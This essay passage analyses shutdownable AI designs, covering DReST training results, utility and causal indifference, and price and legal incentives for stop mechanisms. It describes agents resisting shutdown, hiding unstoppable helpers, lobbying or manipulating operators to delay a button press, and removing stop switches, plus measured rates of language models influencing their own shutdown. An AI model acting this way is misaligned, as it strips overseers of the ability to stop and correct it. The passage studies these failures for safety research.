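The argument also depends on what people do when they discover the unstoppable crane. A neutral parent doesn't mind if they shut it down. But suppose they scrap the crane and leave the parent running, and the parent loses 5 units as a result, regardless of when it is shut down. If hiding the crane cuts the chance of discovery from 80% to 10%, it saves the parent 3.5 units on average, so the parent will give up as much as that to hide it. Thornley suggests that people could discourage resistance by pledging to stop trading with agents that resist shutdown. Such a pledge would also give the parent a reason to hide the crane, because the parent would have something to lose from discovery besides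 its running time.

The threat of being shut down in response won't deter a neutral parent. Thornley gives the example of an agent that can add $1 to its user's bank balance by working or $2 by stealing. Stealing makes an early shutdown 99% likely, and if the agent isn't shut down early, it can add another $100 in the next step. A neutral agent steals, because stealing adds a dollar more than working whenever shutdown comes. A neutral parent would likewise build an unstoppable crane to save 0.1 units, even if people would almost certainly shut the parent down for it.

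Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it with better preferences. This is a good answer for theft, but retraining the agent won't stop a crane it built if the crane is already running. People would have to notice the missing halt routine before the crane started work.

### Training agents to satisfy POST

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested parts of this proposal in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* by training simple agents to collect coins in *gridworlds*, which are small mazes made of squares. In their main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds four more. The best coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

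An ordinary reward would teach the agent always to press the button. The researchers instead used a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), which shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same length. For collecting a coin of value c, the agent receives:

reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run in its series, N is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. The researchers set λ to 0.9. In the third run with two lengths available, an agent that collects the best coin receives 0.9 if it chose the same length in both earlier runs, 1 if it did so once, and about 1.11 if it never did. The agent can't remember its earlier choices and so can't alternate between lengths, so it does best by choosing a length at random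 and then collecting as much as it can.

The researchers scored *neutrality* by how random the choice of length was, from 0 for always choosing the same length to 1 for an even split. They scored *usefulness* as the share of available coin value the agent collected, given the length it had chosen. After training, the DReST agents averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, compared with 0.20 and 0.94 for agents with an ordinary reward. The formula needs an estimate of m, which could be hard to obtain for real tasks, but a rough estimate may be enough. In a further test without the correction for m, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one length offered ten times as much as the other.

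These agents were little more than look-up tables, trained and tested in the same maze. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved on to neural networks, which they trained on 976 gridworlds and tested on 200 new ones. They used two standard training methods, PPO and A2C:

| Training method and reward | Usefulness in new gridworlds | Neutrality in new gridworlds |
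|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The DReST agents were more useful in unfamiliar mazes, possibly because random choices kept them from memorising the training mazes. But as Thorstad notes, the experiments measure performance relative to the length of the run. An agent that takes a coin worth 2 in a short run gets the maximum score, even though it could have taken a coin worth 3 in a longer one.

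Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of similar choices. The model scored 1.00 for usefulness and 0.97 for neutrality on 1,000 new descriptions.

They then gave the language model a way to influence its own shutdown by giving up coins. In their example, shutdown has a 90% chance of coming early, and the model collects 21 coins if it comes early and 46 if it comes late. If the model influences its human overseer, the chance of early shutdown falls to 25%, but the model collects only 8 coins or 30. Influencing the overseer raises the expected total from 23.5 coins to 24.5, so an agent that maximises expected coins would do it. A Neutrality+ agent never would, because it would collect fewer coins whether shutdown came early or late. Over 100 such prompts, the model with ordinary training chose to influence the overseer 91% of the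 time, and the DReST model did so 47% of the time.

A rate of 47% is a large improvement, but it is also about what a coin toss would give, and DReST rewards random choice. The online version of *Towards shutdownable agents* has a better test, with two larger models and 500 prompts in which influencing shutdown lowers the score for every shutdown time:

| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after DReST | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after DReST |
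|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where influencing is the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

Both models ended well below 50%, so DReST did more than make them choose at random. But neutrality requires 0%, and these averages don't separate small costs from large ones.

The researchers also ran control tests to see whether the models were responding to cost. When influencing shutdown cost nothing, the trained Qwen model was close to indifferent, and it favoured influencing shutdown when that improved its score for each shutdown time. Neutrality predicts this pattern, and a parent that followed it would build unstoppable helpers whenever they cost less. The trained Llama model stayed reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score. It seems to have learned something closer to a general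 aversion, which departs from the theory but might be safer if it extended to helpers.

None of these experiments includes a choice of helpers. The gridworld agents can delay only their own shutdown, which uses up steps but no coins, and the language models choose among options that affect only their own shutdown and score. Researchers could adapt the prompts so that a model picks between a stoppable and an unstoppable assistant, and vary the price of the stoppable one. A perfect Neutrality+ agent with no other reason to prefer either assistant would switch to the unstoppable one as soon as the stoppable one cost more. The trained models would probably switch more gradually, since they still gave the costly option a probability of 23% to 30%, although under the theory they should never choose it.

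## Rules and prices that make the stoppable helper win

If a small cost can decide which helper a parent builds, designers can try to make that cost favour the stoppable one. They can add a rule to the parent's decision-making or change what its options cost.

### Rules for exact ties

The mildest kind of rule applies only when two helpers have exactly equal value. A maximiser then has no basis for choosing between them, so its choice depends on its code. If the parent checks its options in order and switches only to a strictly better one, it builds whichever of the two helpers it considered first. If it also switches to an equally good one, it builds the one it considered last. Another program might repeat its choice from the previous project. The parent loses no value under any of these rules, so designers can pick the one they prefer.

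Holtman uses a rule of this kind in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. The agent in his car factory can rewrite its own reward function, and it is indifferent to some rewrites. For example, if a rewrite raised the value of an electric car before the button is pressed from 1 unit to 1.5, petrol cars would still be worth more, so the agent has no preference between making this change and leaving the function alone. Holtman wants to rule out this drift because it would complicate his proofs, so he has the agent choose, among equally good actions, one that leaves its reward function untouched, if there is one.

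The equivalent rule for helpers would be "if the two are equal, build the stoppable one". It works when both cranes are worth 100 units. But if the halt routine lowers the stoppable crane's value to 100 − ε, the rule no longer applies, and the parent builds the unstoppable crane however small ε is.

Holtman's own rule has the same limit. When the magical cat offers six petrol cars for removing the compensation, accepting is strictly better than refusing, so the rule can't prevent it. His proofs therefore also assume a world in which the agent's best choice never involves changing its reward function. He thinks some version of this assumption is unavoidable.

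Rounding can also break a mathematical tie. In the first version of Holtman's simulator, rounding errors delayed the button press by one step in a few runs. A similar error could make one crane score higher than the other in the fifteenth decimal place.

Designers might instead make the parent ask people what to do whenever its options are tied. Carey rejects this in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* because an exactly indifferent system faces ties both wherever it could shut down and whenever its actions could change the chance of a shutdown. It would have to ask almost all the time, so there would be little point in giving it autonomy.

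A narrower rule could make the parent ask only about ties between helpers. This avoids Carey's objection, but exact ties are so rare that the parent would hardly ever ask.

### How much the parent should pay

A more useful rule has a margin, such as "build the stoppable helper if it costs at most 1 unit more". This settles the earlier example of 99 against 100, but it fails if the halt routine costs 5 units, so designers have to decide how large the margin should be. Soares and colleagues left this open, except that they ruled out "at all costs" because it would allow endless checking.

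If the parent assigns a finite loss to failure, it eventually stops checking. Suppose a new halt routine has a 1% chance of containing a hidden fault, and each check costs 0.2 units and halves the chance that a fault remains. If the parent counts a faulty routine as a loss of 1,000 units, the first check is worth 5 units, the second 2.5 and the fifth about 0.3. A sixth would be worth less than it costs, so the parent stops after five. With a loss of a million units, it stops after fifteen.

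A very large penalty causes a different problem. Holtman tests an agent that loses 10,000 units if its reward function changes. It resists the cat's bribe much better, turning down 5,004 petrol cars and giving in only at 5,006. But he warns that in a world as complicated as ours, such an agent might divert a lot of resources to protecting itself from hazards as unlikely as giant meteorites.

The agent would also be easy to blackmail. If somebody threatens to change its reward function unless it hands over two cars, which are worth 4 units, the agent should comply if it thinks the threat has more than a 0.04% chance of being real. Anyone who could cut the cable to a crane's switch could blackmail a parent with the same penalty for unstoppable helpers.

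### A penalty for losing shutdown utility

Holtman uses a penalty of the same size to repair the indifferent agent's neglect of its equipment and helpers. In each time step, the agent calculates V_S, the shutdown utility that it could still achieve if it pursued nothing else from then on. The penalty, which he calls g_c, is:

- −10,000 if V_S is below 5
- 0 otherwise

The penalty counts as part of normal utility. Compensation cancels only the agent's losses in shutdown utility, so the penalty still applies. The penalty also doesn't depend on when people press the button, so it gives the agent no reason to try to influence when they press it.

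The same penalty made the repaired agent give up a petrol car for upkeep in the earlier test, and here it makes the agent choose the stoppable version of the second assembly line. An unstoppable line would lose 20 units in every step after the press, and the agent could earn back only 10 by making electric cars, so V_S would fall below 5.

The penalty works because the agent no longer behaves exactly like a maximiser of its original normal utility. Holtman accepts this as an exception to the fifth requirement, that the agent get on with its job.

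His figures also imply how much the agent would give up to avoid the penalty. The factory runs for 25 steps and earns at most 20 units per step from its first line, or 500 in total. A penalty of 10,000 therefore makes the agent willing to give up everything the line could earn. This does no harm in the simulation, where the agent knows V_S exactly. A real parent would have to estimate V_S, and might use a lot of resources to make sure it stayed above the threshold.

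When V_S stays above the threshold, the parent leaves out the stop function if it costs anything at all. Suppose the second line makes only two petrol cars per step. If it can't be stopped, it loses 4 units per step after the press, while the main line still gains 10 from electric cars. V_S therefore never falls below 6, and the penalty doesn't apply. Holtman didn't simulate this case, but it follows from his formula. With a higher threshold, the penalty would apply to this line but not to a smaller one.

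The repaired agent can also have an incentive to build a device that raises its compensation. It calculates that compensation by estimating what a pure shutdown-utility agent would achieve in its place, and a lower estimate means more compensation. The device lowers the estimate by inspecting the reward function in the agent's core and sabotaging electric car production if it finds pure shutdown utility there. The real agent never has that reward function, so the device never acts, but the compensation still rises. Holtman calls this "virtual self-sabotage". In one simulation, the agent builds the device and then lobbies for an *earlier* press to collect the extra compensation. Holtman gives a more complicated design that removes the incentive.

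### Compensating the parent for only 90%

Another of Holtman's repairs is to multiply the compensation by 0.9. The three-step model from earlier shows what this does, although he doesn't set it out this way. After a press, the parent's total is:

v_S + 0.9 × (v_N − v_S) = 0.9 × v_N + 0.1 × v_S

A tenth of the shutdown utility is now left in the total. If p is the chance of a press, the parent expects:

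v_N − 0.1 × p × (v_N − v_S)

In the example of 99 against 100, the stoppable crane is worth about 98.5 and the unstoppable one 94.5 if the chance of a press is 5%. The parent builds the stoppable crane whenever it thinks a press is more than about 1% likely.

Unfortunately, the formula also depends on p again. With the stoppable crane, the parent now loses 9.9 units if its button is pressed, so it has a reason to keep people away from the button. In Holtman's simulation, the agent builds the stoppable second line, but it also spends two steps lobbying, and the press comes after step 8 instead of step 6.

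The same factor of 0.1 controls how much the parent cares about its helpers and how much it gains by lobbying, so designers can't reduce one without reducing the other. They can hope that the parent loses more by lobbying than it gains. Soares and colleagues discuss a simpler design with a fixed reward for shutting down. They point out that a rough balance may be good enough there when manipulation takes a lot of effort, but it has to be more exact as manipulation gets easier.

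Suppose the parent can lobby once, which cuts the chance of a press by ten percentage points. The table uses the same two cranes:

| Cost of lobbying | Compensation needed to prevent lobbying | Chance of a press above which the parent builds the stoppable crane |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | About 90% | 1% |
| 0.5 units | About 95% | 2% |
| 0.01 units | About 99.9% | 99.9% |

A more capable parent could probably persuade people with less effort. In the last row, the compensation is nearly complete, so the parent builds the stoppable crane only if it is almost certain that somebody will press the button.

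### The engine factory

Both repairs work only if shutdown utility reflects the harm a helper does, so neither ensures that Holtman's petrol engine line has a stop function. If the line keeps running after the button press, V_S doesn't change and the penalty never applies. The agent with 90% compensation keeps a tenth of its shutdown utility, but the engine line doesn't affect that utility either.

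Holtman expects option value to fill this gap most of the time. He also considers penalizing any subagent that can't be stopped, but that would require defining "subagent" and "stopped" without loopholes. Soares and colleagues' general objection to penalties applies here, since the parent gains by finding a helper that the definition misses.

To show how hard the definitions are, Holtman imagines that the agent starts and subsidises a hobby club whose members build petrol engines for its cars for fun. When somebody presses the button, the agent will probably stop paying the subsidy. It is less clear whether it may disband the club, or whether it must stop the members from starting another one with their own money. He suggests that property rights could set the boundary. "Stop" might then mean reducing simple physical quantities, such as motion and energy use, in the parts of the world that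 the agent owns. This rule would cover a crane that the agent owns, but it might not cover one that the agent rents.

He also suggests giving up on a complete definition of shutdown. The button could instead make the agent accept a new normal utility function, which people could write after seeing what was going wrong. If the engines turned out to be harmful, the new function could name the engine line directly. This seems much easier than foreseeing every harmful helper. But the agent would still need some way to stop the line, and it would have had no reason to build one before the new function arrived.

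### Causal indifference

The repairs so far keep the compensation and add something to it. A different approach drops the compensation altogether.

Arbital describes a simple version in which the agent gives normal utility a fixed weight of 75% and shutdown utility 25%, whatever the real chance that the shutdown button is pressed. This removes the agent's reason to make a press more or less likely, but the agent can still choose the circumstances in which the button is pressed. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the button only if the asteroid strikes. A strike then becomes less likely in the futures without a press, so the agent acts as if it had deflected the asteroid.

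Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed a way round this, which *Human Control* calls *causal indifference*. The agent imagines that something outside its world sets the button, without changing anything that happened before. In the version that Carey and Everitt analyse, it maximises:

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

The word "do" marks the outside intervention. Both terms have full weight whatever the agent does, so it has no reason to influence the button. The asteroid trick also fails, because an outside intervention on the button is no evidence about the asteroid.

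This formula keeps the v_S term that utility indifference cancelled. The stoppable crane scores 99 + 0 = 99, and the unstoppable one scores 100 − 1,000 = −900. The parent therefore builds the stoppable crane, even if it considers a press unlikely.

Causal indifference also corrects how the parent values accidents. When the site manager pressed the button after every dropped load, the utility-indifferent parent ignored the accidents and valued its crane at 100 units instead of 92. A causally indifferent parent evaluates accidents as if the button were not pressed, so it values the crane at 92 and would give up as many as 2 units for the device that made falling loads less damaging.

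Designers still have to choose the size of the parent's penalty for a failed shutdown, which Carey and Everitt call k. Their proof sets k above twice the highest normal utility the agent could achieve, divided by the smallest possible chance that shutdown fails. If the agent can achieve at most 100 units and that chance is 1%, k has to be above 20,000. At 0.01%, it has to be above two million. As the smallest possible chance shrinks, the parent comes closer to preventing failure no matter how much utility it gives up. With a lower k, the parent would accept some small risk of failure to save effort, which is probably what most people would want.

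### What causal indifference leaves out

A causally indifferent parent has a reason to obey an order to stop, but no reason to make sure people know when to give one. Carey and Everitt give an example in which an AI can manipulate its operator before the operator decides whether to request shutdown. Without manipulation, the operator requests it exactly when shutdown would be better, but a manipulated operator sometimes fails to do so and can then lose 4 units.

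Manipulating the operator slightly increases the AI's normal reward, and any increase is enough to make the AI do it, even though it isn't trying to avoid shutdown. The operator's expected utility then falls to −0.25, compared with 0 if the AI shut down. Plain utility indifference fails in the same way.

Small costs can decide whether people get the information they need. Suppose a screen that warns the site manager about unstable loads costs 0.1 units and has no other use for the parent. A causally indifferent parent will build a crane with a working halt routine but leave out the screen, so the manager can stop the crane but may not know when she should.

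Taylor herself describes a further problem in *Two Problems with Causal-Counterfactual Utility Indifference* (2016). She traces it to the agent's odd beliefs about how the button relates to what people intend and do. When the agent imagines the button staying up, it includes cases in which people tried to press it and failed. They might then try other methods, such as bombs. Taylor considers telling people not to do this, but finds the idea brittle and unrealistic. On the building site, a manager who finds the button stuck might similarly go to cut the crane's power. A parent that plans for this case could have a reason to guard the power cable, even though it has no reason to guard the button.

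### When plain indifference is enough

Carey and Everitt also work out when an ordinary utility-indifferent agent would be good enough. They give four conditions:

1. Whichever first action is best for normal utility, people still ask for a shutdown whenever they need one.
2. That action also leaves the agent a way to obey.
3. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance that people ask for a shutdown and some chance that they don't.
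4. Whatever the agent does, people can expect to be no worse off than a neutral baseline if it shuts down.

The fourth condition concerns what Carey and Everitt call *caution*, which is meant to stop an agent from making itself indispensable. If a parent agent runs the only pumps that keep a tunnel from flooding, nobody will dare to turn it off. A utility-indifferent agent won't give up any utility to avoid such situations, so caution must not reduce its utility.

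These conditions are hard to meet on a building site. A crane that freezes with a load over people's heads would violate the fourth condition, and a halt routine that sets the load down first takes programming and testing. The second condition is just as demanding, because the cheapest crane has to be one that people can stop. The conditions therefore hold mostly where stop mechanisms were never a problem.

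Even if all four conditions hold, the agent is sure to obey only in situations its own plan leads to. Causal indifference gives a stronger guarantee and doesn't need the second condition, but it still depends on the assumption that the best plan is cautious and keeps people able to judge when to ask.

Carey and Everitt's own proposal turns these assumptions into strict limits. The agent may pursue its task only through plans under which it obeys, people ask for a shutdown when they need it, and shutdown doesn't harm them. This guarantees the result if such a plan exists. But Carey and Everitt note that two of the three limits depend on what people value, and designers who could specify that fully would have much less need for a shutdown button. The proposal also requires obedience with a probability of exactly 1, which no real brake or radio link can provide, so somebody would still have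 to decide what lower probability is acceptable.

### Making stoppable components cheaper

Prices avoid some of these difficulties. Money that the parent spends or saves counts towards its normal utility, so a price can affect its choice even when its shutdown utility ignores the helper, as with the engine line. Holtman's idea of keeping stoppable components cheaper than unstoppable ones relies on this.

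A small discount is enough if the helper stops only when somebody presses the parent's own button. The parent's expected loss from interruptions, L, is then zero, so a discount of 0.2 units outweighs a halt routine that costs 0.1. If the helper has a separate switch and the parent expects to lose 2 units from interruptions, the discount must exceed 2.1 units.

A parent that gets the discount at the time of purchase can buy the stoppable controller and then remove its stop function. If the discount is 3 units and removal costs 0.5 units, the parent keeps the discount and spends 0.5 units to save the 2 units. Paying the discount in instalments, for as long as the crane keeps passing a stop test, would be safer because the parent would then have to connect and maintain the switch. The instalments would also have to cover the work interrupted by the tests.

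A parent may also stop buying components and make its own. Suppose a stoppable controller costs 5 units on the market and an unstoppable one costs 6. The parent could instead design its own unstoppable controller for 300 units and make each copy for 4. For 100 cranes, its own controllers would cost 7 units each, including design, so it buys the stoppable ones. For 1,000 cranes, they would cost 4.3 each, so it makes its own. The break-even point is 300 cranes. If the parent gets better at engineering and can do the design for 30 units, the break-even point falls to 30 cranes. A discount on stoppable components that works on today's systems could therefore fail on more capable ones unless it keeps growing.

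Liability can also make unstoppable helpers more expensive. Holtman expects owners to welcome a stop button on the whole, because it limits the damage an agent can do and so reduces their legal risk. A parent that counts its owner's losses would have the same reason to build stoppable helpers. However, Holtman adds that an agent's harmful behaviour may be very profitable for its owner, who may then not want anyone to press the button.

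### Making removal more expensive

Holtman also proposes making a stop mechanism hard to disable. He thinks an attack that gets the agent to silently disable its button is more dangerous than one that gets it to press the button, so he would put most of the effort into preventing the first kind. In his scheme of signed permission messages, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key from the operations centre to disable the mechanism, and people can protect the centre with locks, computer security and institutional rules.

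A small cost should be fairly reliable at keeping the parent from disabling its own shutdown button. Compensation has removed any large gain from disabling it, so the cost only has to exceed minor benefits such as reusing a battery. The cost can fall a long way as the parent becomes more capable and still exceed those benefits.

A helper's separate switch is harder to protect, because removing it saves the parent L, the output lost to interruptions. Suppose removal takes 10 units of output and L is 2. If the parent's growing skill halves the first figure every year and its growing output doubles the second, removal takes 5 units and saves 4 after one year. After two years it takes 2.5 and saves 8, so the parent removes the switch. A charge set as a share of output would protect the switch better, because it grows with L. If interruptions reduce a crane's output by 2% and the charge for running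 it without a switch is 3% of output, the parent keeps the switch however productive the crane becomes.

Making the stop mechanism hard to remove also doesn't help when the parent writes a helper from scratch, because that helper has no stop mechanism to remove. To cover that case, people would have to control something that every helper needs. For example, the site's power supply could be set to connect only cranes that have passed a stop test. The parent would then have to bypass this check to run an unstoppable crane, which takes more work than leaving a few lines out of a program.

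### A legal duty to provide a stop function

A law can make unstoppable systems more expensive without setting a price. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

This duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending regulation came into force six days earlier and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment and credit-scoring tools, as Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't* explains. For AI built into products with their own safety rules, including machinery and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. An AI crane controller would probably belong to this later group,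 if the law counts it as high-risk.

A parent that maximises normal utility would treat the duty as another expected cost. If an unstoppable crane saves it 2.1 units and the fine is 500 units, the duty changes its choice when the chance of being caught is above 0.42%. The parent would also gain from lowering that chance, so inspectors would need to test cranes themselves instead of relying on the parent's reports.

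The duty might have more effect through the component market. Manufacturers that must fit stop functions for customers in Europe may fit them to every controller, because one production line costs less to run than two. The stoppable controller would then be the cheap standard product, as Holtman hoped, even for buyers the law doesn't cover.

But the Act places its duties on the companies and people who supply and use AI systems. If a parent agent writes a new crane controller halfway through a job, it is less clear who supplied that controller, or whether anyone checked for a stop function before the crane started to move.
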